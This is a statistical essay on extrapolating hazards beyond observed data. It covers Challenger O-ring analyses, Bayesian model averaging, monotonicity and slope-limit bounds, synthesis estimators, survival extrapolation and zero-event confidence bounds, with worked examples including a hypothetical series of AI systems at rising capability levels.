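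Erosion of an O-ring destroys a shuttle only if gas also blows past the eroded ring and the second ring behind it fails. Allowing for these steps, "Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle: Pre-Challenger Prediction of Failure" estimates the probability of a catastrophic joint failure as at least 13 percent at 31°F and at least 2 percent at 60°F. If the six joints fail independently, 13 percent per launch is about 2.3 percent per joint.

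Their interval for erosion came from a parametric bootstrap, which simulates new data from the fitted model, refits the model to each simulated data set and records how much the estimate varies. Every simulated data set follows the same logistic curve, so the interval leaves out uncertainty about the form of the curve. The estimate also depends on what counts as damage. Counting two O-rings that had blow-by without erosion on a flight at 75 degrees lowers the logistic estimate at 31 degrees from 96 to 82 percent, although that flight was 44 degrees warmer than the planned launch. University of Toronto's *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* points out that other versions of the counts are in circulation.

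In 1991 the statistician Michael Lavine objected in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* that the interval was too narrow. He tried other link functions, then dropped the curve and assumed little more than that joints fail independently and that erosion does not become less likely as the temperature falls. Two of the six joints had eroded on the coldest flight, at 53 degrees, so the best-fitting probability there is one third. Under these assumptions, every value from one third to 1 fits the data equally well at 31 degrees. John Pratt, a discussant of Draper's paper, thought the chart showed almost nothing about 31 degrees, except that the probability was perhaps at least 10 percent.

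Draper agrees that the interval was too narrow but defends the practical conclusion. In his analysis, the added uncertainty makes it even more likely that the risk of disaster was above any acceptable level.

### Averaging step by step

Bayesian model averaging treats the choice of model as another unknown with a probability distribution. Draper applies it to the shuttle in four steps.

1. List the models and give each a prior weight, the probability assigned to it before seeing the data. Draper lists six and gives each one sixth.
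2. Fit each model and calculate how probable it makes the observed data, averaged over the plausible values of its parameters. For large samples, Draper approximates the logarithm of this quantity by

   L − (k/2) log n + (k/2) log 2π

   where L is the maximum log-likelihood, k the number of parameters and n the number of observations. The middle term penalises extra parameters.
3. Multiply each prior weight by the result of step 2 and rescale so that the weights add up to 1. These are the posterior weights.
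4. Take the weighted average of the models' probability distributions for the quantity of interest.

| Model | Posterior weight | Mean at 31°F | Variance at 31°F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log, temperature | 0.282 | 0.971 | 0.009 |
| Logit, temperature | 0.286 | 0.900 | 0.023 |
| Probit, temperature | 0.300 | 0.854 | 0.033 |
| Logit, temperature and pressure | 0.064 | 0.878 | 0.031 |
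| Logit, temperature and its square | 0.063 | 0.537 | 0.204 |
| No temperature effect | 0.005 | 0.051 | 0.0003 |
| Average | | 0.88 | 0.047 |

*Probability of erosion per joint. The probit link is based on the normal distribution*

If model i has weight w_i, mean m_i and variance v_i, and m is the overall mean, the variance of the average splits into two parts:

total variance = (sum of w_i v_i) + (sum of w_i (m_i − m)²)

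The first part of the variance is the average uncertainty within the models. The second is the uncertainty about which model to use, which an analyst who keeps only one model sets to zero. For the shuttle, the two parts are 0.034 and 0.014. Their sum is about twice the variance of the logistic model alone, and the 90 percent interval widens to between 0.33 and 1. Draper calculates that the average is about as informative as observing a single joint at 31 degrees.

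The analyst should average the probabilities of the event over the period of interest, not the hazards. In the pump example, the log-linear and linear forms gave 99 and 48 percent probabilities of failure within a year at load 20. With equal weights, the average is 73 percent. Averaging the two hazards and converting the result gives 93 percent, which is wrong because it keeps the weights equal all year. A pump that survives the first months is probably one for which the lower hazard is correct, so the weights have to shift towards the linear form as time passes without a failure.

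### What determines the weights

The weights depend on how well each model fits between 53 and 81 degrees, but the analyst applies them at 31. The three models that differ only in their link function started with equal weights and ended within 7 percent of each other, so an analyst who had started with twice as much weight on one as on another would have ended with roughly twice as much. The weight of the model without a temperature effect fell sharply because that model fits badly in the observed range.

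The earlier example of systems at four levels shows how much this can matter for a hazard. The table averages the power, linear and log-linear curves, with the prior weight not given to the log-linear curve split equally between the other two.

| Prior weight on the log-linear curve | Posterior weight | Average at level 3 | Average at level 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 14.9 | 69 |
| 33% | 35% | 14.7 | 128 |
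| 80% | 81% | 14.4 | 241 |

*Events per 1,000 system-years*

The prior hardly affects the estimate at level 3 because the curves agree there. At level 20 the prior changes the estimate by a factor of 3.5, and the data barely update the prior.

The choice of models to average matters as much as their weights. In the shuttle analysis, the model with squared temperature has 6 percent of the weight but accounts for 43 percent of the total variance. Murray Aitkin, another discussant, left it out of his own analysis because its curve can rise and then fall with temperature, which makes no physical sense for the O-rings. The effect of leaving it out can be calculated from Draper's figures, as can the effect of treating the three link functions as variants of one model.

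| List of models and prior weights | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Draper's six models, equal weights | 0.88 | 0.047 |
| Without the squared-temperature model | 0.90 | 0.028 |
| The three link functions share one model's prior weight | 0.84 | 0.076 |

Without the squared-temperature model, averaging adds almost nothing to the variance, which equals the one Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley got from a single model. Even the approximation in step 2 affects the weights. Adrian Raftery, who also worked on model averaging, advised dropping the term (k/2) log 2π, which would cut the weight of the squared-temperature model from 6.3 to 2.7 percent. Draper reports that doubling any one prior weight left his conclusions qualitatively the same. This is true for the launch decision, since the mean stays above 0.8 in every row, but the amount of uncertainty varies much more.

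More data from warm launches would not fix this. Lavine pointed out in the discussion that as such data accumulate, all the weight goes to whichever listed model fits best above 53 degrees, and both parts of the variance at 31 degrees fall to zero, although nobody has learned anything about the cold. In the four-level example, a thousand times the exposure with the same event rates would make the log-linear curve more than 40 million times as probable as the linear one, given equal priors. The average at level 20 would then be 288 with almost no spread, because of differences of less than one event per 1,000 system-years at levels 2 and 3. Draper replied that the list should grow finer as the sample grows. That helps only if the added models differ from each other outside the data, and the analyst must again choose how they differ.

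### Reasons to average anyway

Draper's main argument for averaging is that the usual alternative, picking one model and reporting its interval, is worse because it gives that model a prior weight of 1 and the rest 0. An average at least includes some of the disagreement between the models. Draper writes that in his examples the overall uncertainty was greater than under any single model. The shuttle is a partial exception, because the squared-temperature model alone has a variance of 0.204, four times that of the average.

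John Tukey thought model averaging had a serious defect. If one reasonable model gives wide limits and several others give narrow ones, adding more narrow ones tightens the averaged limits, even though the wide model may be closest to the truth. He preferred to decide which models were reasonable and then use the most pessimistic one. Draper responded by making near-duplicate models share a single prior weight, which raises the variance in the shuttle example by about 60 percent.

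David Cox, whose survival model appeared earlier, doubted that the weights meant much. He had led a 1988 report on future AIDS cases in England and Wales that showed the results of 11 models side by side, with two pages on their strengths and weaknesses. He said that replacing that discussion with prior probabilities would have introduced "an air of bogus quantification". Draper replied that a government with a fixed budget has to weigh the forecasts somehow, and that officials will do it by intuition if statisticians only list them.

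In Draper's other example, the outcome is known. In 1980 a group at Stanford University collected oil price forecasts from ten economic models under 12 scenarios. Under the main scenario, the models' forecasts for 1986 ranged from $27 to $51 a barrel, and the actual price was about $13. Draper averaged over all the scenarios, using weights based on judgement, and added an allowance for errors in each forecast. The 90 percent interval then ran from $20 to $92. This was a clear improvement, but $13 was still below the 1st percentile of the distribution. He concedes that averaging cannot protect against a possibility nobody listed, and that reserving some weight for "other" does not help, because nobody knows how much to reserve or what to predict with it.

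An average is therefore easiest to defend when a decision needs a single number and the models do not disagree much. For a covariate value far from the observed data, the analyst should publish each model's estimate and weight next to the average, as Draper recommends, and recalculate the average with quite different prior weights. If the decision changes, the average is not a sufficient basis for it, and the analyst can turn to bounds that do not need model weights.

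### Two later approaches to the cold launch

Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, give expert judgement a more explicit role. They reject logistic regression and similar models for forecasts outside the sampled temperatures, and propose a Bayesian model whose structure, they argue, remains correct at every temperature, so that only its inputs need extrapolating. Experts supply those inputs, including a prior probability of damage that they agree on through a structured group process. The model then gives a probability of damage for each assumed strength of the temperature effect, and the decision-maker can use one of these or a lower bound. This method makes clear who supplied the extrapolation, but its estimate at 31 degrees is limited by the experts' knowledge of how rubber behaves in the cold.

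Fygenson (2008), in *Modeling and Predicting Extrapolated Probabilities with Outlooks*, separates model uncertainty inside the data range from model uncertainty beyond it. Data can reduce the first kind, but the second "cannot be data driven". Draper's method uses one set of weights for both. Fygenson instead orders the possible curves by how pessimistic they are and allows only those that match the decision-maker's outlook beyond the data range. A pessimist and an optimist can then agree on the risk at 60 degrees, which is within the data range, and openly disagree about the risk at 31 degrees, which is outside it.

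Reviewers disagreed about the proposal. According to Xuming He's editorial on the paper, *Pessimistic Outlook with an Optimistic Outlook* (2008), McCullagh and Bernardo objected that the proposal lacks a loss function (a statement of how bad each outcome would be) that is independent of the model. The objection matters in practice. A cautious manager could choose a pessimistic curve because a disaster would be terrible, then count the same disaster again when weighing the possible consequences of a launch. Keeping the probability and the loss separate avoids this, but it doesn't settle how to estimate the probability at 31 degrees.

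### Why the disaster does not identify the right model

The explosion is only weak evidence for the steepest curves, because one failure in one launch is compatible with almost any risk. The exact 95 percent interval for the probability of disaster runs from 2.5 to 100 percent. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley's figures allow up to an 87 percent chance that the shuttle would avoid this kind of failure, so a safe flight would not have shown that the figures were wrong.

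Draper's table lets us estimate roughly how much the disaster should change the weights. If the steps from erosion to disaster are equally likely in every model, the probability of disaster is roughly proportional to the mean probability of erosion. The disaster favours the complementary log-log model over the probit model by a factor of only 1.14, and the logit model over the squared-temperature model by 1.7. It lowers the weight of the model without a temperature effect by a factor of about 18 relative to the logit model, but the earlier flights had already made the no-effect model improbable. The launch temperature is also uncertain. KIPAC's *Tutorial* gives the air temperature as 36 degrees, so the outcome was not an observation at exactly 31.

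The case is also a poor test of the methods because statisticians chose to study these data after the shuttle had exploded. In the discussion of Draper's paper, Andrew Ehrenberg asked why it concentrated on catastrophes and not on the thousands of cases in which a model had worked. To judge an extrapolation method, we would need many forecasts at covariate values far from the observed ones, including forecasts for cases where nothing unusual happened.

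Tests of the rubber would have helped the launch decision more than another statistical model. Draper remarks that the engineers that night apparently had no sufficiently relevant studies of how O-rings lose resilience between 53 and 31 degrees. He calculates that inspecting a single joint at 31 degrees would have provided about as much information as all 23 flights did through the six models.

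## Replacing a single functional form with bounds or outside knowledge

An analyst who cannot defend a single functional form at the covariate value in question can make a weaker assumption and report every hazard that it allows. Statisticians call the ends of such a range bounds. Zivich (2025), in *Unifying Statistical and Mathematical Modeling Through a Causal Inference Lens*, shows how wide the range is before any assumption narrows it. Suppose we want the probability of an event if everyone received some treatment. The data show what happened to the people who received it. For everyone else, the probability under treatment could be anything from 0 to 1. The answer therefore lies between

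Pr(event | treatment) × Pr(treatment)

and the same product plus Pr(no treatment). If 70 percent of people received the treatment and 10 percent of them had the event, the range is 7 to 37 percent. If nobody received it, the range is 0 to 100 percent. A covariate value that no unit had is like the treatment that nobody received, so any narrower range has to come from an assumption or from outside information.

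### A lower bound from monotonicity

One of the weakest useful assumptions is monotonicity, that the hazard never falls as x rises. In the four-level example, with 10, 12, 14 and 17 events per 1,000 system-years at levels 1 to 4, this makes the hazard at level 12 at least as high as the hazard at level 4. The lower bound is 17 if the recorded rate is taken at face value, or about 11 if a one-sided 95 percent limit is used to allow for chance in a count of 17. There is no upper bound, because the hazard could stay flat after level 4 or jump to 10,000 and still be monotone. The probability of an event within a year could therefore be anything from 1.7 to 100 percent. Lavine's range of one third to 1 for the O-rings is similar, since its upper end is just the highest value any probability can have.

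Monotonicity gives upper and lower limits on the hazard when there are data above and below the value in question, but these limits may be too wide to use. In the latest follow-up of the ethylene oxide workers, women with up to 500 ppm-days of exposure died of breast cancer at 2.3 times the rate of women with none. If risk never falls with exposure, the increase in risk at 10 ppm-days is roughly between 0 and 130 percent. This range contains all three fitted estimates, which ran from 0.04 to 40 percent.

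The assumption helps more when there are several covariates. In the capability example, suppose the hazard never falls as capability increases and never rises as safeguards get stronger. Each of the four systems has at most the capability of the system at (4,1), and safeguards at least as strong. The hazard at (4,1) is therefore at least 17, the highest of the four rates. This rules out the log-linear fit that gave 10. A fifth system at (3,2) with 20 or 25 events would raise the lower bound to 20 or 25. In the log-linear model, the same difference of five events moved the estimate from 46 to 90.

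Monotonicity still needs a justification from outside the data. A drug may lower the risk of death at moderate doses and raise it at high ones, and a study of moderate doses alone would wrongly suggest that high doses lower the risk further.

### Upper bounds from a limit on the slope

To get an upper bound, the analyst has to limit how fast the hazard can rise. *Bounds on Extrapolated Treatment Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2024) uses this kind of limit in studies that compare people on either side of a cut-off, such as the exam mark needed for a scholarship. Such a study can estimate the scholarship's effect on students near the mark. For students far above it, the effect depends on how they would have done without the scholarship, which the data don't show because all of them received it. The paper assumes that the curve for outcomes without the scholarship is never steeper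 than a known constant C. King and Zeng's proof uses the same steepness condition, but applying it directly to the hazard limits the extrapolated hazard itself. If the hazard is monotone and rises by at most 5 events per 1,000 system-years with each level, the rate at level 12 is between 17 and 57. With a limit of 10, it is between 17 and 97.

*Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) also bounds the average outcome at an uncovered value by comparing it with the nearest covered one, and lets the limit on the slope differ between groups of units. The paper favors this over a parametric model because a parametric model constrains the curve where there are data as well as where there are none, so a wrong form would also bias the part of the answer that could have been estimated from the data alone.

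The limit C is a judgement, and the paper treats it as a setting to vary. An analyst can also work backwards from the highest acceptable hazard. Suppose an operator would accept at most 50 events per 1,000 system-years at level 12. The hazard would exceed that only if it rose by more than 4.1 per level on average after level 4, compared with 3 in the steepest observed step. People who disagree about the whole curve may still agree on whether such a rise is plausible.

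### Taking the limits from the data

Pfister and Bühlmann estimate the limits on the slope from the data. They assume that the curve is no more extreme outside the data than inside. In the simplest version, with one covariate, the slope at every value of x must lie between the smallest and largest slopes within the support. With several covariates, this must hold in every direction. The second-order version limits the second derivative, which measures how fast the slope changes, and higher orders limit higher derivatives.

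For a value x above the data, the construction has three steps.

1. Choose a value x0 inside the data as an anchor. By Taylor's theorem, there is some z between x0 and x for which

   f(x) = f(x0) + f′(z) × (x − x0)

2. The slope f′(z) is unknown because z may be outside the data. Replace it with the smallest observed slope m and the largest observed slope M:

   f(x0) + m(x − x0) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(x0) + M(x − x0)

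3. Repeat this for every anchor, then keep the highest of the lower bounds and the lowest of the upper bounds.

In the four-level example, the slopes between neighbouring levels are 2, 2 and 3. Ignoring sampling error, the anchor at level 4 puts the rate at level 12 between 17 + 8 × 2 = 33 and 17 + 8 × 3 = 41. The anchor at level 1 gives the looser range of 32 to 43, so the bounds are 33 and 41.

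Within the observed covariate range, both bounds equal the curve, so the method changes nothing there. Pfister and Bühlmann also prove that some curves within the slope limits come arbitrarily close to either bound, so only a further assumption could narrow the bounds. If the analyst needs a single prediction, the midpoint between the bounds minimizes the worst-case squared error.

Simulations tested the method on data with two or eight covariates, leaving out part of each covariate's range. The simulated curves were chosen to satisfy the slope assumption, so the tests concern estimation and not whether the assumption is realistic. The estimated bounds approached the correct ones as the sample grew when the initial fit came from random forests, support vector regression or neural networks, but not when it came from a straight-line regression, which could not fit the curve even inside the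 data. In the gaps, the ordinary methods' predictions differed, while the midpoints of the bounds were nearly the same whichever method supplied the initial fit.

Pfister and Bühlmann also used two real data sets to predict the foliage mass of trees from crown area and the age of abalone, a shellfish, from body measurements. They divided each data set into eight groups by crown area or shell length, and predicted each group from the other seven. Standard 80 percent prediction intervals contained too few outcomes in some groups. Intervals that allowed for extrapolation avoided this but were somewhat too wide.

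They take this as evidence that the slope assumption holds in both data sets, though they call it "uncheckable" in general. But six of the eight groups have data on both sides, so only the two end groups test prediction beyond the observed range. Even in those two groups, the new cases come from the same populations as the rest, as they do in the tests of image classifiers.

### The choice of scale

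An analyst using these bounds for a hazard must still choose whether to limit the slope of the hazard or of its logarithm. The ratios between neighbouring rates in the example are 1.20, 1.17 and 1.21. If each further level multiplies the rate by a factor between the smallest and largest of these ratios, the rate at level 12 is between 58 and 80. The table also includes a version with both the rate and x on log scales.

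| Slopes limited for | Level 12 | Level 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate against x | 33 to 41 | 49 to 65 |
| Log rate against x | 58 to 80 | 200 to 380 |
| Log rate against log x | 23 to 36 | 26 to 50 |

*Events per 1,000 system-years, ignoring sampling error*

The linear, log-linear and power curves fitted earlier gave 36, 70 and 26 at level 12, and each estimate falls in the range for its own scale. The ranges in the first two rows stop overlapping at level 6, two levels past the data. No rate at level 12 satisfies the assumptions of both rows, so choosing a scale is an assumption about functional form, even though the analyst has not chosen a curve. A rate of 50 is outside all three ranges, although the data provide no evidence against it.

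The bounds also depend on which derivative is restricted. If the slope rises by between 0 and 1 per level, the range of the two changes observed in the data, the rate at level 12 is between 41 and 77 on the raw scale.

Sampling error would widen all of these ranges considerably. The slope of 3 between levels 3 and 4 has a standard error of about 5.6, and over eight levels an error of that size moves a bound by 45. A range can also be narrow by chance. If level 4 had 16 events instead of 17, every slope would be 2 and the raw-scale range would shrink to a single number, 32. In the extreme case of a record with no events, every observed slope is zero and the range again shrinks to a single number. Pfister and Bühlmann recommend a confidence interval that covers the uncertainty in both bounds, but that interval does not cover the choice of scale or order.

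### Using slopes from other units

When the data contain each covariate value but not the combination of interest, an assumption about how the covariates combine may be enough. Zhang, Chen and Giessing (2025), in *Nonparametric Inference on Dose-Response Curves Without the Positivity Condition*, study exposures such as air pollution, which vary little among people in the same place. Their main example assumes that pollution and location add separately to the outcome. The effect of slightly more pollution is then the same everywhere, so the slope at a given level can be estimated from people who lived at that level and applied to people who never did. For each person, the method adds up the estimated slopes from their actual exposure to the level of interest, then averages the results across people.

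The method cannot give an estimate for a pollution level that nobody experienced, because there are no slopes to add up there. It also requires exposure to vary among people with the same covariates. The four AI systems in the capability example do not meet this condition, because each safeguards score occurs with only one capability score. For a hazard, the analyst would again have to choose a scale, because effects that are additive on the hazard scale are not additive on the log-hazard scale.

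### Synthesis estimators

The other way to narrow the range is to use evidence about the uncovered region. Zivich and colleagues' synthesis estimator combines a statistical model where data exist with a mathematical model where they do not. It can estimate the average effect of a treatment in a population.

1. Divide the target population into people whose covariates the study covers and people whose covariates it does not. The overall effect is then

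   (effect among the covered × their share) + (effect among the uncovered × their share)

2. Estimate the effect among the covered with a statistical model, adjusting for other differences between the study and the target population.
3. Build a model for the uncovered from outside sources, such as trials of similar treatments, studies of how the body processes a drug, animal experiments or expert judgement. It can be a detailed simulation of a mechanism or just a range for the effect.
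4. Give each parameter of the outside model either a range or a probability distribution. With ranges, find the combinations that produce the smallest and largest overall effects, and report these as bounds. With distributions, draw values many times, together with draws for the statistical model, and report the spread of the results.

The outside model replaces the positivity assumption with the assumption that the true effect among people the data do not cover is one of the values the model allows. The data cannot confirm this assumption.

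Zivich and colleagues apply the estimator to an HIV trial from the early 1990s that compared two-drug with one-drug treatment. The outcome was the CD4 cell count after 20 weeks. The 276 women in the trial began with counts between 124 and 771 cells per cubic millimetre. The target population was a cohort of 1,932 American women with HIV, whose counts ranged from 0 to 1,972. About 71 percent of them had counts within the trial's range, 20 percent below it and 9 percent above it.

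For women outside the trial's range, the researchers used drug studies from the same period. These studies gave no reason to expect two drugs to do worse than one, but the researchers cautiously allowed for a loss of 20 cells. They chose upper limits of a 150-cell gain for women below the trial's range and a 100-cell gain for women above it.

| Approach | Gain from the second drug | 95% interval |
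|---|---|---|
| Apply the trial's result unchanged | 41 | 5 to 77 |
| Study only women within the trial's range | 78 | 41 to 115 |
| Ignore the starting CD4 count | 64 | 18 to 110 |
| Extrapolate the statistical model | 51 | −47 to 150 |
| Synthesis | 50 to 94 | 23 to 120 |

*CD4 cells per cubic millimetre at 20 weeks*

In the synthesis bounds, the covered women contribute 0.71 × 78, or about 55 cells. The uncovered women subtract at most 0.29 × 20, or about 6, and add at most 0.20 × 150 + 0.09 × 100, or 39. The synthesis interval rules out average harm from the second drug, which extrapolation does not, mainly because the researchers had ruled out large losses in advance. Nobody knows the true effect in this cohort, so the example does not test whether they were right.

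The bounds are fairly narrow because the trial covers most of the women. For a woman who starts with a count of 1,000, the trial provides no information, so the bounds are the assumed range, from −20 to 100. Likewise, the bounds on a hazard at a single covariate value outside the data are whatever range is assumed for it. Zivich and colleagues list time-to-event outcomes among the extensions that still need work.

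### Extrapolation as certainty that nothing changes

Zivich and colleagues point out that plain extrapolation is a special case of synthesis. A log-linear hazard model with room for outside information is

log h(x) = a + bx + m(x)

where m(x) is zero inside the data and describes any departure from the fitted line beyond them. Extrapolating the fitted line sets m(x) to zero everywhere, with certainty. An analyst who rejects synthesis because outside knowledge is weak, and extrapolates instead, is therefore claiming to know exactly what happens past the boundary.

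A default that better reflects the uncertainty keeps m(x) centred on zero but lets it vary. If the log-linear curve's slope on the log scale could be off by up to 0.1 per level in either direction after level 4, its estimate of 70 at level 12 would become a range of 31 to 156.

In simulations based on HIV trials, Zivich and colleagues found that extrapolation worked well when the trend in the trial continued beyond it. When they instead made the treatment's benefit level off above a starting CD4 count of 300, the trial's limit, and shrink above 800, extrapolation overestimated the average effect by 22 percent. Its 95 percent intervals contained the true value in only 7 percent of the simulations with 1,000 trial participants. Allowing the slopes to change, with the possible changes centered on zero, left the estimate just as wrong, but the intervals were more than twice as wide and contained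 the true value 95 percent of the time. Synthesis with good outside information had almost no bias and similar coverage, with much narrower intervals. But the researchers drew that information from the simulated target population, so the result shows how much accurate information can help, not how often analysts have it.

### A constant or a changing hazard

An example from the *survextrap* package shows the same choice in survival analysis, although it extrapolates in time rather than to a new covariate value. It uses data from a five-year trial in head and neck cancer. Two models fit the radiotherapy-only patients in the same way up to year five. One keeps the hazard constant after the last death in the data, which is the package's default. The other lets the hazard rise or fall smoothly until year 20.

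| Data | Hazard after year 5 | Mean survival over 20 years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | Constant | 5.14 years | 4.00 to 6.73 |
| Trial | Free to change | 5.11 years | 3.81 to 7.13 |
| Trial and cancer registry | Estimated from the registry | 5.76 years | 5.04 to 6.57 |

Without the registry, the extrapolated hazard is much less certain when it is free to change, but the interval for mean survival is only about a fifth wider. This is partly because the first five years contribute 2.9 of the 5.1 years of mean survival, and both models estimate that part from the same data. The more restrictive model's narrower interval does not reflect any extra evidence about years 5 to 20. The registry supplies such evidence from similar patients followed for up to 25 years. Adding the registry data cuts the width of the interval by more than half compared with the free model and raises the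 estimate of mean survival by over seven months.

*A simulation and case study to evaluate the extrapolation performance* tested the package on 1,000 simulated trials. Without longer-term data, assuming a constant excess hazard from the disease led to considerable underestimates of survival. Letting the excess hazard change removed only part of this bias and gave intervals that were wider than necessary. Adding outside data improved the estimates even when the hazard in those data was 20 percent too high or too low. This is encouraging for analysts with imperfect sources, but the simulated registry followed the same kind of patients through the years being extrapolated.

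### What outside knowledge must get right

Outside knowledge helps most when it rules out hazards that the data allow. In the cancer example, general mortality figures set a floor for the hazard, on the assumption that patients die at least as fast as other people of the same age and sex. This floor made the estimated hazard between years 20 and 40 much less uncertain. Knowledge of how the trial drug, cetuximab, works also affected its estimated benefit. Cetuximab strengthens radiotherapy, whose effect should last only five or six years. The drug adds an estimated 1.11 years of survival over 20 years if its effect on the hazard never fades, but 0.84 years if the effect disappears between years five and six.

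Zivich calls a model vacuous if changing its parameters can produce any answer. The structure of such a model contributes no information, so its answer depends entirely on the evidence for the parameter values. Other models exclude some answers through their structure. One model of COVID-19 vaccination, for example, assumes the vaccine works only through antibodies, which excludes any protection through other parts of the immune system. An analyst who uses a detailed mechanistic model for a hazard should find out which answers its equations exclude whatever the parameter values, and whether evidence supports excluding them.

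The analyst can include expert judgement in the same calculation but has to decide how much weight to give it. *survextrap* converts a judgement into imaginary data. For example, an expert might expect 72 percent of the patients alive after 40 years to survive another year. Treating that estimate as data on 1,000 patients gives an interval of 70 to 75 percent, while treating it as data on 100 gives 63 to 80 percent. If the expert only extended the trial's trend by eye, including the judgement would count the trial data twice.

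The outside evidence must apply to the conditions in question. A bench test of cold rubber is relevant to a cold launch if the seal fails the same way in both, and a trial of a similar drug is relevant if both drugs work through the same mechanism. Zivich and colleagues add that some conceivable study must be able to answer the question. They also suggest running the outside model within the range of the observed data and comparing its predictions with the observed outcomes. A poor match is reason to distrust the model, but a good match does not validate it outside that range.

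## Bounding the hazard when no event has been observed

A record with no events puts an upper limit on the hazard only under the conditions in which the units ran. To bound the hazard at any other covariate value, the analyst has to assume something about how fast the hazard can change with the covariate.

### The 3/E bound

Suppose units run for a total exposure E at one covariate value, with a constant hazard h. The expected number of events is hE, and the probability of seeing none is exp(−hE). The 95 percent upper bound is the hazard at which this probability has fallen to 5 percent:

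exp(−hE) = 0.05

h = −log(0.05)/E = 2.996/E, or about 3/E

After E system-years without an observed event, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the hazard is 3/E a year, which is 0.003 for 1,000 system-years. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is 4.6/E. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2009) gives the same formula with a correction for events that go unnoticed. If an operator detects only half of all events, the 95 percent bound doubles to 6/E.

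Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for X-rays that 167 patients had received without a serious reaction. The upper bound on the risk is 3/167, or 1.8 percent, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent (0.15 percent). If the new agent were as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78 percent chance of seeing no serious reaction in 167 patients, so the absence of reactions is very weak evidence that the new agent is safer.

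Using the upper bound as if it were an estimate can understate a related risk. In a screening programme that Winkler and colleagues describe, about 13,000 healthy newborns had tested negative for a rare disorder before one baby tested positive. If the test's false-positive rate is set at the bound, 3/13,000, the probability that the baby has the disorder is 1.8 percent. Their best estimate of the false-positive rate is lower, which raises that probability to 5.3 percent.

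### Why the bound does not carry over to a new covariate value

Suppose units ran at covariate values x1, x2, … with exposures E1, E2, … and had no events, and we want to estimate the hazard at a higher value x*. If the hazard is log-linear in the covariate, any hazard L at x* is compatible with this record.

1. Pick any L, however large, and write the log-linear form so that it passes through L at x*:

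   h(x) = L exp(−b(x* − x))

2. The likelihood is the probability of no events at any of the observed values:

   exp(−[E1 h(x1) + E2 h(x2) + ...])

   It can never exceed 1.

3. Make the slope b steeper. Every observed value is below x*, so every h(xi) shrinks towards zero, the sum in the brackets goes to zero and the likelihood approaches 1.

The record therefore does not rule out any value of L, and the upper bound at x* is infinite. The table shows this for a bound at level 6 based on 1,000 system-years at level 4.

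| Hazard at level 6, per year | Tenfold growth per level | Hundredfold | Thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 0.005% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 0.005% | 90% |

*Probability of no events in 1,000 system-years at level 4*

Running the systems at level 4 for longer would rule out some combinations of hazard and slope, but a steeper slope can always make up for the extra exposure.

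A linear form can give a finite bound. If the systems had run for 250 years at each of levels 1 to 4, the steepest line that stays at or above zero and has at most three expected events would reach 0.01 a year at level 6. This bound is finite only because the analyst chose a linear form, and a straight line that is close to zero at four levels cannot climb quickly afterwards.

### Adding a limit on the slope

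To get a finite bound under a log-linear form, the analyst has to state how fast the hazard can grow. Suppose each unit of the covariate multiplies the hazard by at most exp(B), and all the exposure is at the highest observed level. At a distance d above that level, the hazard is at most exp(Bd) times the hazard at the observed level, which is itself at most 3/E. The bound is therefore

(3/E) exp(Bd)

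| Largest growth per unit | Bound at d = 1 | Bound at d = 2 | Probability of an event within a year at d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.006 | 0.012 | 1.2% |
| Tenfold | 0.03 | 0.3 | 26% |
| Hundredfold | 0.3 | 30 | almost 100% |

*Bounds per year after 1,000 system-years without an event*

Ten times as much exposure would lower each bound by a factor of ten, but assuming hundredfold rather than twofold growth changes the bound at d = 2 by a factor of 2,500.

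When the exposure is spread over several levels, the same reasoning gives

h(x*) ≤ 3 / [E1 exp(−B d1) + E2 exp(−B d2) + ...]

where d1, d2 and so on are the distances from x*. With tenfold growth, a system-year one level further down counts for a tenth as much. An operator with 10,000 clean system-years at level 3 and 1,000 at level 4 has the same bound as one with 2,000 at level 4. Adding up all the exposure as if it were at level 4 would make the bound 5.5 times too low.

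The slope cannot be estimated from a record without events, so the limit has to come from outside the record. Toxicologists faced this problem when they looked for safe doses of possible carcinogens. Mantel and Bryan (1961), in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents*, start with 100 mice that developed no tumours at a given dose, which puts the risk at that dose below 4.5 percent with 99 percent confidence. They wanted a dose with a risk of at most 1 in 100 million. Showing this directly would take some 460 million mice without a tumour, which is not feasible.

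They therefore assumed a slope on the probit scale, which measures risk in standard deviations of a normal distribution. The slope was one standard deviation per tenfold change in dose, much shallower than the 10 to 50 usual for fast-acting poisons. A shallow slope is cautious when extrapolating down to a safe dose, whereas extrapolating up to a dangerous level calls for a steep one. With this slope, the safe dose is 1/8,300 of the dose tested. Testing 1,000 mice instead of 100 would raise it to 1/1,000, and doubling the assumed slope would raise it to about 1/90.

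Mantel and Bryan point out that only the true curve's average slope over the gap has to satisfy the limit. The same is true of exp(B), so a hazard that jumps at some threshold does not break the bound if the total rise stays within exp(Bd). They also acknowledge that the data cannot test the assumption. Greenhouse (1999) reports in *A Selection of Mantel's Contributions to Laboratory Research* that the US Food and Drug Administration nevertheless adopted their definition of a virtually safe dose for a time.

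Chip makers still estimate failure rates at lower temperatures from tests at higher ones. Analog Devices' *Details of reliability calculations* describes testing parts at 125°C and dividing the failure rate by 77 to estimate the rate at 55°C. The 77 comes from an assumed activation energy, the constant that determines how strongly heat speeds up a failure. If the true activation energy were half as large, the correct divisor would be about 9, and the published rate would be almost nine times too low.

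### Planning exposure before a step

An operator can also turn the formula round and calculate how much clean exposure to collect before moving to a higher level. To keep the bound at the new level below a target, the operator needs

E ≥ 3 exp(Bd) / target

If the hazard can grow up to tenfold per unit of the covariate, bounding it at 0.01 a year takes about 950 event-free system-years for a point half a unit beyond the observed range, 3,000 for one unit beyond and 30,000 for two.

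Small steps also require less total exposure, because the operator collects evidence closer to each new level. The totals below use the formula for several levels, which still counts earlier exposure at its reduced value.

| Route to a level two units higher | System-years needed before each step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One step of two units | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Two steps of one unit | 3,000, then 2,700 | 5,700 |
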